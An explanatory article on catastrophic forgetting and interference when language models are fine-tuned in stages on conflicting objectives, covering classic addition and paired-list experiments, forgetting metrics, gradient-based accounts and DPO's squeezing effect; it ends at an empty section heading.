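# Catastrophic forgetting and interference in language models fine-tuned on successive conflicting objectives

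## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when later training makes a neural network abruptly lose much of what it had learned. A network that has mastered one task can get most answers on it wrong after a few rounds of training on a second. Psychologists described the effect around 1990 in small networks they had built as models of human memory. It matters for language models because developers train them in stages. Each stage starts with the network from the previous one, and later stages may teach it answers that conflict with what it learned before.

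### Training a language model

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The computer runs some examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then works out, usually by backpropagation, whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses only the current examples, so if the current training data contain nothing from an old task, nothing in the calculation preserves the model's performance on that task.

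Pretraining starts from random weights and trains a model to predict the next token across a vast collection of documents. Fine-tuning is any further training of that model, usually on much less data, and sequential fine-tuning means training on one dataset after another without mixing them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of what fine-tuning changes. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been fine-tuned, answered in two sentences and stopped.

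Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of several ways to fine-tune a model, trains it to reproduce example answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes SFT as the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, but on a smaller and better dataset.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) gives the loss on each pair as −log σ(β(m − m₀)). Here m is the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability minus the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability, and m₀ is the value of m in the starting model. The developer sets the constant β, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as m rises above m₀. Because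 m measures only the gap between the two answers, DPO can lower the loss while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most reinforcement learning of language models is on-policy, meaning the answers come from the current version of the model. SFT and DPO usually train on a fixed dataset instead.

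LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for any of these methods. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a 2,000 by 2,000 table of weights, which holds 4 million numbers, a LoRA addition of rank 8 is the product of two thin tables that hold 32,000 numbers in total. LoRA can still change old behaviour because the model computes its answers from the sum of the original weights and the additions.

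### The addition experiment

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the experiment that made the problem known. They trained a small backpropagation network on 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9). Once the network had all of them right, they trained it on the 17 corresponding "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. The network learned the twos easily, but its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds, to 1% after ten, and to zero by fifteen.

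Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in networks of this kind, but they had tended to describe the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of units and the size of the training steps, giving the network extra practice on the old material, and freezing some of its weights, but none of this helped enough. They found the same collapse in a second experiment, with lists of paired items. A network that practised old and new material together learned both, so the collapse did not come from a lack of capacity.

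Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks on a different task, recognising items they had studied one after another. These networks also rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones either declined or fluctuated, whereas in people it improves. Adding units did not eliminate the forgetting. The networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, though the loss was still large.

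In a 1999 review of a decade of this work, Robert French attributed the forgetting to overlap in the hidden layer, the units between a network's input and its output. Each input activates many hidden units. If two inputs activate some of the same units, they depend on some of the same weights, so correcting the network's output for one input changes its output for the other.

Catastrophic forgetting can occur even in a network with only two weights. In this example, the output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), which solves the task. Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects the output for this input, so training lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5. The network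 now solves task B, but its output for task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Training on both tasks together would have found the weights (0, 1), which solve both, but training on B alone never changes the second weight.

Sharing weights also lets a network apply its learning to inputs it has never seen, so it is hard to remove overlap without weakening that ability. Several researchers in the 1990s made the hidden patterns sparser, with fewer units active for each input. This reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised less well and were worse at telling items apart. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found that when they first trained a network on a random sample from a domain with strong regularities, such as English words, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. Language models are pretrained on an enormous sample of text before fine-tuning, so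 results from small networks that started with random weights may not carry over to them at full strength.

### Stability and plasticity

Any system that keeps learning faces the stability–plasticity trade-off. It needs plasticity to learn new material and stability to retain the old. Catastrophic forgetting results from too little stability. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes the opposite failure, entrenchment, in which early learning becomes so fixed that the system cannot properly learn later material.

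In older networks, early-learned items become entrenched because backpropagation multiplies each error by the slope of the unit's response curve, which is nearly flat where the output is close to 0 or 1. A unit that has settled at one of those extremes hardly changes, even when its answer is completely wrong. Adding a small constant to the slope lets the unit keep learning. In simulations by Mermillod and colleagues, a constant of 0.1 removed the advantage of early-learned items, and the advantage returned when they set the constant to zero. They also found that catastrophic forgetting of early items was much lower once those items were entrenched.

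A low forgetting score alone is weak evidence of a good method, since a network that learns nothing new forgets nothing. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) proposed also reporting a measure they call intransigence. They train a reference network on all the tasks' data together, then subtract the sequentially trained network's accuracy on the newest task from the reference network's accuracy on that task. If the reference network reaches 0.88 and the sequential one 0.80, intransigence is 0.08. Methods that hold the old weights firmly in place tend to lower forgetting and raise intransigence.

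The best amount of forgetting may not be zero. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting continuously while networks learned a single task, and varied the networks' size and training settings. Training was most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting. Too little forgetting slowed adaptation, and too much made learning unstable.

### Accuracy before and after

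The usual way to measure forgetting is to test the model on task 1, train it on task 2, and test it on task 1 again. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, extended this to a sequence of T tasks with a measure called backward transfer. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i in order, then backward transfer is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over every task except the last. This difference is the final accuracy on task i minus the accuracy just after the model learned it. Backward transfer is positive if later training raised accuracy on earlier tasks on average, and negative if it lowered it.

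Suppose a model scores 0.90 on task 1 right after learning it, and 0.70 after learning task 2. There is only one earlier task, so backward transfer is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. If the model scores 0.84 on task 2, its final average accuracy is 0.77. A model that scored 0.77 on both tasks and forgot nothing would have the same average.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call large negative backward transfer catastrophic forgetting, but set no threshold for "large". In one experiment, they trained a network on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass through each task's data, −0.25 with two, and −0.40 with five. It grew more negative partly because a network that learns each task better has more accuracy to lose. But the final average accuracy also fell, from 0.53 to 0.43. When they shuffled all 20 tasks together, extra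 passes raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89.

Average forgetting, a measure from Chaudhry and colleagues, subtracts the model's current accuracy on each old task from the best accuracy it ever reached on that task, then averages the results. In the two-task example it is 0.20, the same size as backward transfer but with the opposite sign. Over longer sequences the two can differ in size. In the paper's own example, a model scores 0.7 on task 1 at first, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it learns three more tasks. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2, measured from the initial 0.7.

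It also helps to know the model's score before it trained on task 1. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) therefore includes a baseline from before any training on the task, and for some scores divides the later drop in performance by the original gain. If the model in the example started at 0.65, it gained 0.25 from training on task 1 and then lost 0.20 after training on task 2, which is four-fifths of the gain. If it started at 0.10, the same drop would be a quarter of the gain. This baseline is especially important for language models because they can often do much of a task before being fine-tuned on it.

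Averages hide a good deal too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that items of knowledge are not interchangeable, since remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count, item by item, the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 on 100 questions could mean 20 questions lost and none gained, or 25 lost and 5 gained. (They use "backward transfer" for the gains alone, so their figures do not line up with those of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato.)

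On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are due to chance. If two models guess at random between two options, a quarter of the questions will appear forgotten, because the first model is right half the time and the second is then wrong half the time. Harmon and colleagues subtract the share that guessing would produce, assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the options. With four options, a model that scores 0.90 is wrong on a tenth of the questions, so it has presumably guessed correctly on about a third as many, or 0.033 of the total. If it later scores 0.70, it would get 30% of those wrong by chance. The correction is 0.033 × 0.30, or about one question in a hundred. It is much larger for weak models and for tests with few options.

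### Log-probabilities and margins

Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, but researchers can also track the probability a language model gives each answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-perplexity, a common summary, is the average of these log-probabilities with the sign reversed. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* defines forgetting as the rise in log-perplexity since the model finished the task, and counts any improvement as zero.

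When two answers compete, the natural measure is the margin, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. For example, a question about a contested custom might have one answer that appeals to universal human rights (the universalist answer) and another that defers to local culture (the relativist answer). If the margin is relativist minus universalist, a negative margin means that the model gives the universalist answer the higher probability. The table shows two possible effects of later training, using natural logarithms. The share is the relativist answer's probability divided by the combined probability of the two answers.

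| Margin before | Margin after | Relativist share before | Relativist share after | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.0 | −1.0 | 0.2% | 27% | Universalist both times |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 45% | 55% | Changes to relativist |

In the first row, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 150, but a test that records only the more probable answer shows no change. In the second row, a shift less than a tenth as large reverses the result. Chaudhry and colleagues note that classifiers normally output the label with the highest probability, so a margin can change greatly without affecting the output as long as it stays on the same side of zero. Sanati and colleagues point out more generally that converting behaviour into a performance score loses information.

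Large margins are also easier to produce than they look. If training makes every token of a 50-token answer a tenth more probable, the log-probability of the whole answer rises by almost 5. A researcher usually supplies the two answers in a test. When the model writes freely, it may produce neither of them, and its typical answer may keep the same stance even though the margin between the supplied texts has moved. But a change in margin can also change what users see if the model's output is drawn at random according to the probabilities, as it often is in chatbots. If the two answers in the first row were the only possible ones, the relativist answer would then appear about once in four tries instead of once in four hundred. So a change in margin is good evidence that training has altered the model, but fairly poor evidence of what a user will see, which someone has to check by reading the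 model's answers.

### Forgetting, interference and overwriting

Interference is any harmful effect, large or small, that training on one thing has on performance at another. Psychologists distinguish two directions, which *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) illustrates with a person who learned Italian and is now studying French. In retroactive interference, learning French makes Italian harder to recall, and in proactive interference, knowing Italian hinders the person's French. Catastrophic forgetting is retroactive interference at its most severe. A drop in a score from 0.90 to 0.88 is interference, but few researchers would call it catastrophic.

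Researchers still do not agree on a definition of forgetting. Sanati and colleagues test for it by having a learner generate its own predictions, training it on them, and checking whether its predictions change on average. These predictions contain no new information, so any change must be a loss of old information. They reject the view, held by many researchers, that any change in the weights is a sign of forgetting. They prove that a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, passes the test even though its parameters change with every observation. Networks that learn by gradient descent fail it, even when the task stays the same.

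Sanati and colleagues also require that a measure of forgetting exclude justified changes of belief, which before-and-after measures fail to do. Suppose a developer trains a model to give distances in miles and later retrains it to give them in kilometres. Accuracy on the first task drops to zero and backward transfer is as bad as it can be, but this is deliberate overwriting. If the retrained model also made more mistakes in arithmetic, that would be interference. The scores look alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which old answers the second round of training was supposed to replace.

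## When do two training objectives conflict?

For any given input, a language model has one set of probabilities for what comes next. A second round of training therefore has to replace old answers only where it trains the model to answer the same inputs differently. Pairs of objectives fall into unrelated tasks, cross-domain conflicts and same-prompt conflicts, depending on whether they cover the same inputs and, if so, whether their target answers match.

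### Unrelated, cross-domain and same-prompt

Two tasks are unrelated when they use different inputs and the answers to one have no bearing on the answers to the other, as with translating recipes and repairing computer code. One model can do both, but training on one may still make it forget the other, because forgetting doesn't require conflict. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on addition facts involving one, then on facts involving two. The two lists were compatible, and both included 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 with the same answer. Training on the second list still made the network forget the first, and initially disrupted even the two sums they shared.

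In a cross-domain conflict, the objectives reward opposed stances on different inputs. A developer might train a model to criticise essays bluntly and then to criticise poems gently. One model can satisfy both objectives if its tone depends on the kind of text. The universalism–relativism experiment of December 2025 set up this kind of conflict by rewarding universalist answers in one domain and relativist answers in another. The risk is that the second stance spreads to the first domain.

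In a same-prompt conflict, the objectives favour different answers to the same input. For example, a model trained to give distances in miles might be retrained to give them in kilometres. If the prompt asks only how far Rome is from Paris, no setting of the weights makes both answers the most probable one. Mixing the two sets of examples only produces a compromise. With equal numbers of each, the SFT loss is lowest when each answer has a probability of one half. Under DPO, one pair contributes −log σ(β(m − m₀)) to the loss and the reversed pair contributes −log σ(−β(m − m₀)), where m is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities and m₀ is the same difference in the reference model. Their sum is smallest when m = m₀, so equal numbers of opposed pairs pull the model back to its starting preference.

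"Input" here means everything the model receives, including the developer's instructions and any earlier conversation. If one set of examples begins with "use miles" and the other with "use kilometres", the inputs differ and one model can satisfy both objectives, which would be impossible without such a context cue. The cue does not guarantee that training will produce such a model, as a classic memory experiment shows.

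### The paired lists

In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list of eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". Once they knew the whole list, they learned a second one with the same syllables and new adjectives. Psychologists call this the A-B, A-C design, because each item A is paired first with B and then with C. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) reports that people who had reached more than 90% on the second list could still recall about half of the first. Control groups suggested that the passage of time did not cause this forgetting.

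The two lists paired the same syllables with different adjectives, so they would be a same-prompt conflict if the syllable were the only input. But people in the experiment also knew which list they were being asked about, and McCloskey and Cohen gave their network the same information. Some input units represented the syllable and others the list, so no two inputs with different answers were identical. They trained the network on the first list and then on the second. After the amount of second-list training that left people about 50% correct on the first list, the network was near 0%. Given "dax" and the cue for the first list, it produced the adjective from the second. But a network trained on both lists together learned both perfectly, so weights that solved both existed.

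McLaren repeated the experiment with two pairs per list and examined the weights to find out why sequential training missed such a solution. During training on the first list, that list's cue is always on, so it carries no information, and the network can reduce its error by linking "dax" to "regal" regardless of the cue. Training on the second list then penalises "regal" whenever "dax" appears, which destroys the link. A lasting solution needs a hidden unit that becomes active only when "dax" and the first list's cue occur together, because training on the second list would leave that unit unchanged. Alternating between the lists produces such a solution because "regal" is then sometimes right and sometimes wrong for "dax", and only the cue distinguishes the cases. McLaren also modified backpropagation to favour such units, and the modified network learned two eight-pair lists in sequence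 and kept both.

A network with one output and no hidden units shows how much a cue can help. Let an output of 1 mean "regal", the first list's adjective for "dax", and −1 mean "keen", the second list's. Let s be the fraction of active input units that "dax" on one list shares with "dax" on the other. Starting from zero weights, training on the first list brings its output to 1 and also raises the second list's output to s. Training on the second list must then lower that output by 1 + s to reach −1. A fraction s of this change carries over to the first list, whose output ends at 1 − s(1 + s).

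| Overlap s | Output on the first list after training on the second | Do weights exist that solve both? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.8 | −0.44 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | No |

If one unit represents the syllable and one represents the list, the overlap is 0.5 and the old answer weakens but survives. If four units represent the syllable instead, the overlap rises to 0.8 and the network gives the wrong adjective. Learning both answers is impossible only when the overlap is complete, but sequential training fails well before that point. A cue that makes up a small part of the input gives little protection against forgetting unless the network has already learned to attend to it.

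People do not always avoid interference better than networks do. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found catastrophic interference in people learning movements under some conditions and apparent immunity under others. The best training schedule may also differ between people and networks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) reports that people learn several tasks in succession with little interference and do worse when the tasks are mixed, while standard deep networks show the opposite pattern.

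### Similar tasks

The paired lists combine similar inputs with different answers. When the answers are also similar, greater similarity between tasks can mean either more forgetting or less. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found both patterns in networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

Similarity between old and new classes can reduce or increase forgetting. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then learned a second pair of classes. It forgot less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. In another experiment, the network first learned four classes together, two of animals and two of objects. When it then learned two new kinds of object, it lost more accuracy on the old object classes than on the animal classes.

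Ramasesh and colleagues use a simplified network, in which the second task changes only the last layer, to explain why forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar. Each new training image changes the output for an old image by an amount that depends on the overlap between the features the network detects in the two images and on the size of its error on the new one. Very different tasks cause little forgetting because the overlap is small, and nearly identical tasks cause little because the network already gets the new images right.

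How similar two tasks are depends on how the network represents their images, and therefore on its earlier training. A network trained only to separate ships from trucks has not learned to represent animals differently from objects. All the later tasks therefore overlap with the first, and the less similar ones produce larger errors. A network that has learned animals and objects together represents the two differently, so training it on new objects causes little forgetting of the animals. To test this explanation, Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category to the first task, using images from classes that neither task used. This made the network more likely to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it could reduce forgetting.

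They also varied similarity directly, by blending images and labels from the first task with those from a dissimilar second task. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends. The single-output network behaves the same way. Suppose it has learned to output 1 for one input, and a second input that doesn't overlap with the first has a target of −1. If the network then trains on a blend with a proportion λ of the second input and its target, its output for the first input falls by λ(1 − λ)/(λ² + (1 − λ)²). The fall is zero when λ is 0 or 1, 0.3 when λ is a quarter or three-quarters, and 0.5 when λ is a half.

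Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity here because the answers become more alike as the inputs do. In the paired lists, the answers stay opposed even when the inputs are similar, so forgetting increases with input similarity until the old answer is lost. The rule that intermediate similarity is worst therefore should not be applied to objectives that require opposite answers to nearly identical prompts.

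Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, studied something closer to a cross-domain conflict. They taught 305 people where six imaginary plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the seasons; for example, every plant's winter position might be 120° clockwise from its summer position. After 120 trials, participants spent another 120 learning six new plants, then returned to the original six without feedback on the winter positions. The rule for the new plants was the same as before for some participants, differed by 30° for others, and differed by 180° for the rest. One learner could follow both rules because they applied to different plants. Holton and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network on each participant's sequence of trials.

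Networks whose rule changed by 30° learned the new plants quickly, but then applied the new rule to the old plants as well. Networks whose rule changed by 180° learned more slowly and returned to the old rule without interference. Consistent with this, the networks represented both sets of plants in the same plane of the hidden layer after a 30° change, but in two planes at right angles after a 180° change.

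The geometry of the answers explains why the opposite rule did less harm than the similar one. Each answer consists of four coordinates, two for summer and two for winter, and all the answers that fit one rule lie in a plane within that four-dimensional space. Changing the rule by some angle tilts the plane by half that angle. A 30° change tilts the plane by 15°, while a 180° change tilts it by 90°, so the two sets of answers have no direction in common. How opposed two objectives sound is therefore a poor guide to how much they will interfere in a network.

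People showed the same pattern more weakly. Among those who had learned the second rule, the probability of wrongly applying it to the old plants was higher after a 30° change than after a 180° change, by 0.08 to 0.31 (95% confidence interval). After a 30° change, 38 of the 80 people, whom Holton and colleagues call lumpers, mostly used the new rule on the old plants. The other 42, the splitters, went back to the old rule. Lumpers were better at working out a plant's winter position when they had never been told it, with an average accuracy of 0.81 against 0.69, where 1 is exact and 0 is the opposite side of the ring. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions (0.67 against 0.60).

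Holton and colleagues produced a similar split in networks by changing only the size of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights applied the new rule to the old plants with a probability of 1.0. The probability was 0.20 for networks with large starting weights, but these were worse at applying a rule to untrained cases. The amount of interference can therefore differ greatly between two learners that face the same conflict in the same order. These were very simple networks, and Holton and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to the deep networks in current AI systems.

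### Facts that contradict what a model knows

New information can also conflict with a general pattern instead of a particular stored answer. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, trained a small network on the properties of eight living things, including a robin, a canary and a salmon, and then trained it on one new animal by itself. When the new animal was a trout, which swims like other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like other birds, the network learned quickly and with little damage to its earlier learning. A penguin, which swims but cannot fly, took many more presentations and considerably degraded the network's knowledge of related items. The penguin conflicted with the pattern the network had learned for birds, not with an earlier answer to the same prompt, since the network had never been trained on penguins.

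Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, made a similar comparison in language models, using direct contradictions. They first trained GPT-2-small, an early, small language model, on 2,000 simple facts, such as a person's mother tongue. After further training on 1,000 new facts about invented people and places, the model was about 93% correct on the original 2,000. In the contradictory version, they trained the model on the 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 others, and then on statements that contradicted some or all of those 1,000. The original 2,000 facts were unrelated to the contradictions.

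The table gives the results for full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and for training restricted to the 8,000 neurons that earlier training had used least.

| Contradictory facts | Unrelated facts still correct, full fine-tuning | Contradictory facts learned, full fine-tuning | Unrelated facts still correct, least-used neurons | Contradictory facts learned, least-used neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
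| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 21.8% | 28.3% |

The losses in the table are all interference, since training was meant to overwrite only the contradicted answers. Under full fine-tuning, the model lost more than three-quarters of the unrelated facts in every case. Restricting training to little-used neurons preserved most of these facts only with ten contradictions, and in that case the model learned almost none of the new answers. Clemente and colleagues saw the same tendency in the larger models GPT-2-XL and GPT-J-6B.

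It is less clear how much of this damage comes from contradiction itself. Full fine-tuning needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones, and extra training can cause forgetting by itself. But the LoRA runs by Clemente and colleagues are good evidence that contradiction matters. They used identical settings for both kinds of fact, and the contradictory ones still did far more damage, even though the model learned them less well.

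The size of the effect is harder to trust. Ten contradictions did more damage than 1,000, which is hard to explain if contradiction alone determines how much is lost. Clemente and colleagues tested non-contradictory new facts only in sets of 1,000, so their results don't show how much damage intensive training on ten such facts would have done. They also trained GPT-2-small with a step size 50 times the largest they tried when searching for suitable settings for GPT-2-XL. Gentler training might have preserved much more of the model's earlier knowledge.

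Their facts were also short statements with one right answer. Clemente and colleagues ask whether trying to change a model's values would do similar damage, but they did not test this. They point out that people who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet did not have to forget that it had once been called one. People keep both facts and attach a date to each, which serves as a context cue.

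## Why does training on one subject change answers on another?

A language model uses largely the same weights for every subject, so a training step on family customs can change its answers about free speech. The size and direction of that change depend on how the two subjects use their shared weights. For a single small step, we can use calculus to work out the change almost exactly.

### One training step

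Suppose a model has trained on one objective, with loss L₁, and now takes a step on a second, with loss L₂. Each loss has a gradient, g₁ or g₂, which is a list with one number per weight. The number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent changes the weights by −η g₂, where η is the step size. To find the effect on the first loss, multiply each weight's change by the rate at which L₁ responds to that weight, and add up the results:

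change in L₁ ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

If the dot product of the two gradients, g₁ · g₂, is positive, the step on the second objective also improves the first. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and the step causes interference. For example, if g₁ is (2, 1) and g₂ is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, and a step of size 0.1 raises L₁ by about 0.1.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five Qwen and LLaMA models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model four multiple-choice tests and trained it on the questions it got wrong. They then took the questions it had got right whose gradients had a negative dot product with the training gradient, and split them into thirds by how negative the dot product was. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 49% of the most negative third but only 1.4% of the least negative third.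 Every model forgot more of the most negative third on every test, although for LLaMA 3.2 3B on medical questions the difference was just 12.6% against 11.1%.

A dot product is a sum over weights, so changes to some weights can help the old objective while changes to others harm it. In most of these cases, between half and three-quarters of the weights had gradients of opposite sign for the old and new questions. When Yang and colleagues froze those weights and trained only the rest, the models forgot almost nothing, as long as the calculation included all the questions the models were meant to keep. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that removing the opposed part of the step prevents nearly all the forgetting.

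*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar intervention. Freezing the components that two tasks shared before training on the first task gave better results on the second than ordinary fine-tuning did. The gains ranged from 2% to 84% across all models and task pairs. But freezing also limits how much training can change a model, which may account for part of the gain.

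### When curvature matters

The first-order formula treats g₁ as fixed, but it changes as the weights move. A more accurate formula adds a term for the curvature of the first loss:

change in L₁ ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂) + ½ η² (g₂ᵀ H₁ g₂)

H₁ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each entry of g₁ changes as each weight changes. Because the new term contains η², it is negligible next to the first term for small steps, unless the first term is itself close to zero, as it is when the model has just finished training on the first objective. Training tends to stop where g₁ is small.

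The two-weight network first learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1) and was then trained to output 0 for (1, 0). If the loss is half the squared error, the first task leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5), where its loss and gradient are both zero. A step of size 0.1 on the second task lowers the first weight to 0.45, which raises the first task's loss to 0.00125. The curvature term accounts for all of this increase because the first-order term is zero. After this step, the first task's gradient g₁ is no longer zero and opposes g₂, so the first-order term also contributes to the damage from the next step onwards.

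The network's output for the first task changes sooner than its loss. The output falls from 1 to 0.95 in that first step, a drop proportional to the step size, so tracking outputs shows a change that the gradient of a fully trained loss does not show.

### From training signal to log-probability

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how a training step on one input changes a model's log-probabilities on another. For the choice of a single token, their result is:

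change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

The calculation runs from right to left, starting with G, the training signal. In SFT, G is the model's current probability for each token on the training input minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the model already predicts the correct token with near certainty, the signal is close to zero.

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which carries the signal from the training input to the other input. A model gives every token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Each entry of K is the dot product of two gradients, one for a token's score on the training input and one for a token's score on the other input. If K is close to zero, training on one input barely affects the other, however strong the signal.

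The term A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. It depends only on the model's current predictions for the observed input. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes it as a centring operation that subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities, from every token's change. This keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

In the table below, the model chooses among three tokens and currently gives them the same probabilities on both inputs. The second token is correct on the training input. The step size is 0.2, and K halves the signal.

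| Token | Current probability | Signal G | Change in score on the other input | Change in log-probability on the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.042 |
| Second (correct) | 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.07 | +0.078 |
| Third | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.02 | −0.012 |

The second token's margin over the first rises by 0.12 in both scores and log-probabilities. A subtracts the same amount from every token at a given position, so only K and G determine how much the margin between two tokens there changes.

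Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 makes the network more confident that other 4s are 4s. It also makes the network more likely to call a 9 a 4, because the two digits look alike and K between them is large. Its predictions for images that look very different hardly change. These effects accumulate over many steps, and the trained network gives "9" a noticeably higher probability on images of 4s.

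In a language model, K depends on the answer as well as the prompt. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of many possible answers to 500 prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the correct answer to one training question also became more probable as an answer to other questions, where it made no sense. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations.

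They also found that answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another regardless of meaning, apparently because they shared phrasing. Two texts can therefore be similar in the kernel while differing in subject or opinion. If two essays defend opposite views in much the same style, training on one may make some of the other's wording more likely.

### Preference pairs and the squeezing effect

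DPO sends out two signals at once, one that raises the chosen answer and one that lowers the rejected answer. Each reaches other inputs through its own kernel:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × (K⁺G⁺ − K⁻G⁻)

Both signals contain the factor β(1 − a), where a = σ(β(m − m₀)). Here m is the model's current margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and m₀ is the reference model's margin, as in the DPO loss. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.05 when the two margins are equal. It drops to about 0.005 when the model's margin is 30 above the reference, so DPO almost stops training on pairs the model already separates well. When the model's margin is 30 below the reference, the factor rises to 0.095.

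This weakening depends on which reference model the developer uses. If the second stage of training uses the model from the end of the first stage as its reference, the factor starts again at 0.05 for every pair, however large the pair's margin already is. The factor also depends only on the pair in the current step, so if that step shifts a margin in another subject, nothing in the DPO loss corrects the shift.

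Lowering the probability of the rejected answer causes what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When a training step pushes one token down, it raises the scores of all the other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token's score rises the most, so when the scores are converted to probabilities, that token can take probability from the rest. The table shows one large step without a chosen token to push up.

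| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability started below 0.01, yet the second and third tokens together lost almost 0.1. Squeezing is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely and the model gave one alternative a much higher probability than the rest. If all the tokens start equally likely, the probability removed from the rejected token spreads evenly among the others.

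The chosen answer's signal cancels this squeezing effect where both answers have the same preceding text, as at the first word where they differ. After that word, the preceding text differs and squeezing can dominate. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable even as the margin between them grew. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Those top choices need not form a good answer or resemble either answer in the pair.

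As a test, the researchers first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. This reduced the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

### One shared direction and two private ones

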